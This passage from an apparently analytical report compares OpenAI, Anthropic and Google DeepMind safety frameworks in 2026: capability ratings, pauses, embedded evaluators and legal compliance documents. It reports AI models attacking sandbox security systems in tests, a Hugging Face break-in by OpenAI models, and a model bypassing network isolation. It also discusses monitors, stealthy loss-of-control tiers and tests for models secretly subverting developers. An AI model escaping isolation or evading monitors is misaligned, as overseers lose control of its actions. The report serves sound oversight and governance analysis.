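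OpenAI concluded in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so it could release the model. It said harm could come from attackers using the model or from the model taking unauthorised harmful actions.

OpenAI relied on refusals, automated classifiers and later detection of suspicious accounts to defend against attackers. In one set of tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still did not refuse 8.5 percent of the requests. The classifiers may have stopped most of those, and OpenAI promised to publish more about its testing in Astra's system card. The September announcement did not include a figure for all the layers together, which OpenAI would need to support a claim that its safeguards are sufficient.

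OpenAI based a test for unauthorised actions on the Hugging Face break-in. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned work. Without the protections that OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original environment, and Astra never did. OpenAI had focused on this behaviour when training Astra, so the result is good evidence that the training worked in situations like the test, but weaker evidence of how Astra behaves in unfamiliar ones. OpenAI also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop actions that may be unauthorised.

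OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but restrict its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers before extending them to security defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI accepted these interruptions at launch and intended to reduce them later.

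### How this compares with version 2

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not halt development after the September rating because it announced at the same time that it was satisfied with the safeguards. A partial slowdown came in the preceding weeks, while OpenAI was still unsure about the rating.

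This sequence is defensible. OpenAI had worked out by September 1 what protections it wanted for a model like Astra in development and at release, so it had arguably met the condition for ending a halt before one could begin. OpenAI also closely followed its separate rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development. It isolated Astra's workloads and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools 25 days before the rating.

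The defence is weaker on the timing of work on OpenAI's next models. OpenAI had held back some large reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra. On August 28 it restarted the largest paused run, and four days later it declared the existing version Critical. Because the run restarted before the halt rule formally applied, OpenAI never had to say publicly whether a halt on one model also covers its successors.

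OpenAI also had no published Critical standard when it rated Astra, although it had acknowledged in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It wrote the standard for Astra while it was judging the model, and published the standard and the verdict on the same day. The announcement doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group, so readers can't tell what the group recommended or whether its members agreed.

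### GPT-6 Cyber

On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and rated it Critical. CNA reported that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High. OpenAI researchers had used the new model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classified as high severity. They had also used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown.

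OpenAI first released the model to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised security work such as testing a client's defences by attacking them. It planned to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks. It had also reported 304 critical Linux findings to the software's maintainers, with proposed fixes.

The 2023 scorecard would have blocked this release, since vetting customers did not lower a model's grade. Releasing the model to a small group of professionals, as version 2 allows, is a reasonable way to help defenders, who need to find flaws before criminals do. Safety then depends mostly on vetting customers and keeping their accounts secure, and OpenAI has said less publicly about how well these measures work than about Astra's refusals.

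### OpenAI's pauses after its security incidents

According to Fortune (2026), the break-in at Hugging Face in July involved GPT-5.6 Sol and another unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra was not involved. OpenAI had rated Sol High in cybersecurity, and version 2 requires protections against misaligned behaviour when a company uses such a model internally at large scale. It is unclear whether a test involving many agents counts as internal use.

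OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, which were its employees' coding agents, long-running sessions and frontier training runs. It hadn't extended that monitoring to every run in which a model used tools. It later tested its production safeguards against the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it, but it hadn't been using them where the break-in happened. Changing the definitions of High or Critical would not have fixed this gap in coverage.

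Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research clusters for any work that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. Under its new monitoring rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

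On September 20 a research model in training bypassed its network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese summary of OpenAI's November post on managing risk. It has since built a system that can cut off the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own shutdown mechanism.

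OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra. In November it cited its safety standards but didn't connect the decision to a threshold. Version 2 of the framework would have blocked the release if the safeguards were insufficient, so the framework and OpenAI's wider caution may both have been reasons to withhold the model. Outsiders can't tell which was decisive without an account of what the Safety Advisory Group concluded.

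### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is hard for outsiders to judge because most of the evidence is internal. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and pointed to earlier research in which people had struggled to estimate such effects accurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

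METR found evidence of such a speed-up six months later, publishing its findings on November 5 after studying Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks. Its main estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People still directed the work and used the models mainly as research assistants.

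METR's estimate of 1.9 is slightly below the doubling that Anthropic's threshold requires, but the interval extends well above two. The baselines also differ. Anthropic compares progress with a period without significant help from AI, whereas METR compared recent progress with a period that ended in October 2025, when researchers were already using AI to write code. If that help had already raised the earlier rate, METR's figure understates the acceleration by Anthropic's measure.

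thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, who concluded from the report and the text of the RSP that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. He also points out that the acceleration is much harder to see in Anthropic's public models alone. The estimate reached 1.9 only when METR included several models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider relying on published benchmarks could therefore have missed the crossing, which is a strong argument for giving assessors access to internal models.

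Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That estimate is hard to reconcile with progress that has not quite doubled, even allowing for bottlenecks elsewhere in research. METR's own criticism of the earlier survey also applies here, and the benchmark trend is much better evidence.

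Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply. He accepted that heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, arguing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers accelerate. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to the RSP.

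Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of the story. The report is consistent with Zinner's more specific account of a declaration based on expected future models.

### The 14-day wait

Williams and Freund explain that when a model crosses this threshold, the RSP commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap. It doesn't require a pause.

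In November Anthropic slowed down anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the abilities of future ones. It had also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, and would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace.

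Amodei himself recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. METR found that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, so a new one arrived roughly every month or two. With a 14-day wait, each model could still spend several weeks helping to develop the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days would probably have kept most of them out of their successors' development. Even the longer wait would slow progress without stopping it, because older models can continue the research.

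The shorter wait still gives staff time to test a model before it starts shaping the next one. Anthropic also used the delay in training to move people into security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following the legislation Amodei wants, which would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic was therefore acting outside the RSP and can end the wait or the release pause without breaking any promise in that policy. Amodei still considers a full stop to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

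### Google DeepMind's early warnings

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that models had crossed its alert thresholds, which it sets below its critical capability levels (CCLs). In June it announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the CCL. It responded by testing its models' cyber abilities more often and speeding up work on safeguards. In August Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer before answering, crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google released it with extra protections as a precaution. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the cyber alert threshold in November, and Google DeepMind again judged that the model was below the CCL.

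These alerts worked as the company intended, prompting preparation before a model was thought to be dangerous. In the same months, OpenAI and Anthropic also had models with worrying but inconclusive biology results. Both treated the threshold as crossed, which brought their full set of safeguards into force. Google DeepMind called its result an early warning, which formally requires only a response plan, though it also added protections. A company's label for an uncertain result can therefore determine what its framework requires. Because the companies used different tests, the contrast doesn't show that Google DeepMind was less careful with an equally capable model.

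### Outside assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work within a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company's framework requires this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers had already given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, but the developers had to approve any non-public information it disclosed.

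In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. SecureBio and Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, have more limited access. METR's study of research speed was a separate project that began months earlier.

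OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Apollo's agreement in most detail. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and test whether its models could secretly work against their developers, and whether its safeguards would notice. They will examine four claims:

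- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Demanding tests do not draw out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

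Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is much more critical. It reports that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to, and that Transluce gets only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the companies and assessors published these terms themselves. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and the agreements, but agrees that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

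Time and scale limit what assessors can learn even when they have access. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had significantly worse judgment than human researchers. Apollo's four months should allow a far more thorough investigation.

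Anthropic's agreement with METR is currently the stronger of the two companies' arrangements because METR has broad access and can publish without approval. But both companies still choose their own assessors, and neither has let an assessor decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Delays and their causes

OpenAI and Anthropic chose most of the following delays without citing a threshold. The hold on OpenAI's largest run is the least clear case because it also concerned future versions of a model that OpenAI was about to rate Critical.

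| Company and delay | When | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops frontier models in research clusters from running code or reaching the internet | July 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks | Summer 2026 | To strengthen isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI holds its largest reinforcement learning run | Until August 28, 2026 | To establish new safety and security requirements |
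| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | After September 20, 2026 | A model's unauthorised internet access |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Autumn 2026 | More time needed to meet its safety standards |
| Anthropic postpones training of its next model by at least six weeks | November 2026 to January 2027 | More time for safeguards; no incident |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | November 2026 | To let safety and security catch up |
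| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models to improve future ones | Announced November 30, 2026 | To slow AI that improves itself |

The next table covers the threshold findings themselves, including those that a company made as a precaution.

| Threshold and model | Date | Who judged | What changed | What the company delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons threshold, Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic, as a precaution | First use of ASL-3 protections | No delay announced |
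| Google DeepMind, cyber alert, Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Google DeepMind | More frequent tests, faster work on safeguards | No delay announced |
| OpenAI, High in biology, ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | OpenAI, as a precaution | Safeguards for a High model | No delay announced |
| Google DeepMind, weapons alert, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Extra protections at release | No delay announced |
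| OpenAI, possible Critical in cybersecurity, Astra | August 7, 2026 | OpenAI | Stricter isolation, monitoring of all use with tools | Astra work that didn't meet the new controls |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity, Astra | September 1, 2026 | OpenAI | Stronger refusals and monitoring, limited access to advanced cyber abilities | Parts of development and release, before the rating |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity, GPT-6 Cyber | November 5, 2026 | OpenAI | Release to selected, vetted customers | Access for other approved customers, by some weeks |
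| Anthropic, automated research, expected future models | November 2026 | Anthropic, after METR's estimate | Roadmap goals for automated research apply | No delay required by the RSP |

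## The separate frameworks written for regulators

Since May 28, 2026, OpenAI has had two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework is its voluntary policy, and the newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Anthropic made the same split five months earlier. Google appears to use one document for both purposes.

### What California and the EU require

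California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and an analysis for the California Assembly called its approach "very light-touch". Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework and comply with it. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects that the framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company.

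The developer decides what to promise on each subject. It can weaken a promise later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

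In Europe, developers can sign a Code of Practice that sets out how to meet the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows roughly what the Code expects, though METR warns that the example may not follow it exactly. The developer always analyses four risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines tiers of capability, including at least one that its models haven't reached. It also describes the safeguards for each tier and estimates when its models will reach it.

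### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the framework that California requires. In the EU it is the public summary of a "Safety & Security Framework", so a fuller, unpublished text presumably exists. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for, among other things, internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
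|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1, 2 and 3 |
| Main risk areas | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Internal use | Safeguards for Critical models in development and for large-scale use of models rated High in cybersecurity | Some cases, where a model might get around oversight |
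| Highest level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | No separate rule |
| Careless competitors | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on three conditions | No such clause |

The legal framework's lower harm floor widens the range of harms that OpenAI has to analyse, but it does not make a model reach the next level any sooner. A cyberattack on a hospital network that killed 60 people and cost $2 billion would count under the legal framework but fall far below the floor in the voluntary one. However, OpenAI judges its models by what they can do, and its legal tiers for weapons and cyberattacks describe almost the same abilities as the voluntary framework's High and Critical levels.

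### How the tiers match High and Critical

| Risk area | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Almost the same as High, but adds substantial help to small organisations | Same as Critical |
| CBRN | Same as High for biology and chemistry | Same as Critical for biology and chemistry |
| Loss of control | No match | No match |
| Harmful manipulation | Not defined | Not defined |

Tier 1 has no equivalent in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. For weapons, Tier 1 covers both models that are little better than a search engine and models that give experts minor help. Under OpenAI's 2023 scorecard, the first kind would have been rated Low and the second Medium.

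Tier 3 for cyberattacks has the same definition as Critical, so Astra should have been in Tier 3 from the day OpenAI rated it Critical. OpenAI therefore has no higher cyber tier for future models, though METR's example calls for one. OpenAI also doesn't list the safeguards each tier requires. It promises "appropriate" mitigations and won't release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, whereas the Preparedness Framework at least requires a halt when a model reaches Critical.

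The loss-of-control tiers are based on both competence and stealth. A Tier 2 model does long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and is so stealthy that monitoring can't rule out that it is escaping human control.

If Kestrel were High in AI self-improvement but had no ability to deceive, it wouldn't reach Tier 2 for loss of control. None of the legal tiers has a speed test like the one for Critical in self-improvement. The legal framework is more specific about deception, because the Preparedness Framework covers it only in Research Categories, which have no thresholds. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

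Manipulation is back on OpenAI's list a little over a year after OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. The Code is the likely reason, since METR's example always includes manipulation among the four European risks. OpenAI still hasn't defined a threshold for it and continues to think that monitoring after release defends against influence operations better than testing before release. The legal framework therefore lists the risk without changing much about how OpenAI handles it.

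### Internal use and the Irish board

OpenAI applies the legal framework to models that it has released and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally, if the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. It doesn't list those cases. California's Act is broader, because it requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use in general, and gives evading oversight as one example. Internal use could also cause a disaster in other ways, for instance if an employee used an unreleased model to design a weapon.

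OpenAI may still comply with the Act, which requires a company to describe its approach but doesn't prescribe one. The state has another source of information, because large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal risk, by default every three months.

The legal framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU. The Irish company's board oversees the risks in the EU, but the Preparedness Framework gives that board no role. OpenAI doesn't say whether the board could block a European launch that the chief executive wanted.

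The legal framework is harder to change quietly. OpenAI's lawyers manage updates to it, and material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board. OpenAI then has 30 days to publish the changes and its reasons for them. It also promises to review the framework at least once a year and to write a plan to fix any failure to follow the European Code.

### Anthropic's compliance framework

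Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the Act. According to Anthropic, the document covers cyberattacks, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It also describes capability tiers, safeguards, and how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

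Like OpenAI's legal framework, Anthropic's compliance framework covers some risks that the company's voluntary policy, the RSP, handles less formally. The RSP has no threshold for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, but Anthropic assesses both in its compliance framework.

Anthropic said it kept the two documents separate because the compliance framework would meet legal requirements, while the RSP set out what it believed best practice should be, even where that differed from the law. It also praised the Act for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their safety practices as competition grew. Two months later, Anthropic removed the pause commitment from the RSP. It did so openly and gave its reasons, but the legal framework did not prevent the change.

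### Google's single framework

Google doesn't appear to have published a separate framework for regulators, and it doesn't identify its Frontier Safety Framework as the one it uses to meet legal requirements. The text of version 3.1, from April 2026, suggests that it could serve that purpose. Google DeepMind now promises to review at least once a year whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The framework also uses terms from European regulation, such as "post-market monitoring", and cites Anthropic's announcement about SB 53 in a footnote on the work that informed it.

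Google's new Tracked Capability Levels may help as well. California's floor of 50 deaths is low enough that a threshold for "severe" harm might miss some cases the law covers, and a threshold for "significant but not severe" harm could catch them. Google gives no figures for either term, so this is a guess about why it added the levels.

If this is Google's legal framework, a dispute about whether Google followed it could become a dispute about whether Google broke the law. Gallagher describes a possible example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies. In February 2026 Google released an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations after a material increase in performance,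 but a spokesperson said the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied.

The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. She doesn't prove this, but a regulator could ask Google whether it is true.

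### Does the legal document promise less?

The best test of this criticism is a dispute that began before OpenAI had a separate legal text. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card said that this rating activated the associated safeguards. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out the protections against misaligned behaviour that the Preparedness Framework requires for large-scale internal use, and argued that this broke California's new law.

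Nolan (2026) reported the company's defence in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require those protections only for models that also have long-range autonomy. It didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

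The same rule came up again after the Hugging Face break-in. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put the misalignment safeguards in place.

The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex would be much harder to bring under the Frontier Governance Framework. The Preparedness Framework names a safeguard and the rating that triggers it, so an outsider can ask whether OpenAI had the safeguard. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises mitigations it considers appropriate and a documented justification for accepting the remaining risk. A prosecutor would have to argue that OpenAI's judgment was unreasonable or that the justification didn't exist. OpenAI hasn't linked the new document to that dispute, but publishing it weakened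 that kind of claim.

Critics say much the same of Anthropic. Gallagher considers its compliance framework significantly thinner than the RSP because it defines tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Calvin objected that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei replied at length in late 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the reply as defending both the compliance framework and the RSP changes as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

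The flexibility argument has some merit. If a company could be prosecuted for missing any target in its safety policy, its lawyers would have good reason to remove the ambitious ones. Google's framework could be an example, since it is apparently a single text and much of it is only recommended. But legal risk probably isn't the main explanation, because Google was already recommending security levels in February 2025, before California passed its law.

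The size of the penalty weakens the argument further. Gallagher compares the maximum of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation at the time. A company that size can afford to be fined for missing a target, though it may worry more about publicity and what a court case would reveal. The lack of a legally binding promise therefore matters less than critics might think.

Separate documents also make little difference when a company wants to change a promise, though they matter when it breaks one that is still in place. If the RSP had been Anthropic's legal framework, Anthropic could still have dropped the pause commitment as it did, by publishing a new version with a justification.

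California's ban on misleading statements covers part of that gap, because it applies to what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in general as well as to its legal framework. OpenAI could break the law if it claimed to have met a Preparedness requirement that it knew it hadn't met, but probably not if it failed to meet the requirement and said nothing.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. OpenAI has since said that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and called for national rules that include independent assessment. Gallagher warns that audits won't help much if the standards are weak. She argues that an auditor would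 probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic wrote it to be easy to pass. She would rather have an independent expert body write the standards under a federal regulator, as happens with American accounting rules.

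## Design ideas that passed between the companies

A feature that appears in two frameworks isn't always a copy. One company may have borrowed it from the other, both may have taken it from an outside source, or both may have solved the same problem in the same way. Four tests help to tell these apart:

- Date: one company published the idea before the other.
- Acknowledgement: the later company names the earlier one as a source.
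- Wording: the two texts share distinctive phrases or an unusual structure, and not just a subject.
- Common source: no outside document, such as a research report or a law, explains both texts.

An earlier date proves little by itself, because one company is nearly always first. In this section, the case for borrowing is strong if the later company credits the earlier one for the particular feature. It is moderate if there is no such credit, but the texts are close and no common source fully explains the similarity. It is weak if a common source explains the match, or if the texts share little more than a subject.

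Similar names do not always mean that one company borrowed from another. Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels a year after OpenAI introduced Tracked Categories, but the two terms mean different things. OpenAI's 2026 legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, has the same title as Microsoft's older safety policy, but the title is general enough that the two companies could have chosen it separately.

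### What the companies acknowledge

OpenAI is the most specific of the three companies about what it borrowed. In a footnote to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, it writes that its adoption of Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". Anthropic had introduced its pair of reports six months earlier. The footnote uses Anthropic's name for the first document, which OpenAI's main text calls a Capabilities Report. Companies don't usually say "adoption" about their own inventions, and no common source is known, though "parallels" could describe a coincidence. There is a strong case that OpenAI borrowed the division of the evidence into two documents, but it kept its own method of testing models against preset scores.

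In a second footnote, OpenAI says that Meta's framework informed "in part" the five tests a risk must pass to become a Tracked Category. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies, describes Meta's approach as focused on "net new" outcomes, and one of OpenAI's tests has the same name. But Meta asks whether people could already achieve an outcome with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models, while OpenAI asks whether they could achieve it without frontier AI, for example with the tools available in 2021. If another company releases a dangerous model, the same ability may therefore stop being net new under Meta's definition but remain so under OpenAI's. OpenAI doesn't say where the other four tests came from.

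Google DeepMind's acknowledgements are broader. The company says its framework draws on the wider discussion of such policies, and a footnote to version 3.0 lists its reading, including a British government paper on emerging safety processes, METR's comparison of companies' policies, Anthropic's RSP, OpenAI's announcement of version 2 and the Forum's technical reports. Version 3.1 added Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework for California. Google doesn't connect any of these to a particular feature of its framework. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counts four editions of the framework in 23 months, so the company has had several chances to be more precise. The footnote shows that Google knew its competitors' texts but doesn't prove that it borrowed from them.

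Anthropic credits METR, then called ARC Evals, with the idea of a responsible scaling policy. It doesn't appear to credit OpenAI or Google DeepMind with any particular feature, though it may still have borrowed from them. Its framework came first, so it had less to borrow at the start, but it has rewritten much of its policy since its competitors published theirs.

### Cases without an acknowledgement

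The conditional promise at the centre of all three frameworks came from METR, which published its proposal within days of Anthropic's first policy. The beta version of OpenAI's framework acknowledged earlier policies of this kind only in general terms. There is therefore strong evidence that the idea spread from METR, but only weak evidence that OpenAI took it from Anthropic in particular.

The order of events is less clear for AI research. OpenAI's beta covered it in December 2023 as part of model autonomy. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* shows that Google had made machine learning research a separate domain by May 2024. In February 2025, Google recommended different security levels for models that accelerate research and models that automate it. Eight weeks later, Anthropic split its research threshold in two, and two weeks after that, OpenAI made self-improvement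 a separate category.

All three companies now ask both whether AI could replace researchers and whether progress has sped up. Google was probably the first to separate these questions. But the case that the companies borrowed from each other is weak, because none credits another and their thresholds differ so much that a laboratory moving at 2.5 times its old speed could cross one company's threshold and not another's.

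RAND's scale is the common source for security levels, and both Google and Anthropic refer to it. Google cites specific pages of RAND's report and says it has adopted the report's goals, not its lists of specific measures. It also acknowledges that RAND didn't design the scale for risks from AI research and misalignment, but says it uses the scale there because it is the most useful reference available. OpenAI didn't adopt RAND's scale and instead lists general security standards, such as ISO 27001 and the US government's FedRAMP.

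Safety cases existed before frontier AI. In 2025, Google required them for models at its critical capability levels, and OpenAI announced its own in late 2026. OpenAI compared them to the documents used in aviation and nuclear power, which is probably where both companies found the idea. Google may have shown OpenAI that safety cases could work for AI models, but the evidence that OpenAI borrowed the idea from Google is weak.

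The companies also added provisions on misalignment at different times. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* records that Google covered deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims, in February 2025. Ten weeks later OpenAI created Research Categories for sandbagging and for undermining safeguards. Anthropic's current threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings followed in 2026. The three provisions share little beyond their subject, which researchers had discussed for years, so the case that the companies borrowed from one another is weak here too.

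The evidence of borrowing is stronger, though still moderate, for the definition of a novice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) prints the companies' biological thresholds together. Anthropic's covered help for "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's covers "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". METR quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, published in May 2025, a month after OpenAI's text, but that version changed only a footnote on security, so Anthropic's phrase must date from March 2025 or earlier. OpenAI had already written about "novices" when it assessed its deep research product, so it may have taken only the definition from Anthropic. The companies may also have consulted the same biosecurity experts.

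There is also moderate evidence that OpenAI's competitor clause drew on Anthropic's. Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards since 2023, and widened that right six months before OpenAI published section 4.3. OpenAI promises to stay "more protective than the other AI developer". According to the Forum, Anthropic's policy at the time promised "more conservative safeguards than the other AI developer". If so, OpenAI's limit on loosening its safeguards may also have come from Anthropic. However, the Forum's quotations need checking, because it joins two separate phrases from OpenAI's clause into one. Both companies also faced the same competitive problem, which could have led them to similar clauses independently.

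It is harder to judge whether OpenAI got the idea of a separate compliance framework from Anthropic, and the evidence is moderate at best. The law explains why both companies published compliance frameworks, but not why both kept them separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI could see Anthropic's example, but its lawyers could easily have thought of the same solution. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to separate the two, arguing that the separation was unnecessary.

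The table also includes two ideas discussed later in this section.

| Idea | Who published it, and when | Acknowledged? | Close wording? | Common source? | Case for borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
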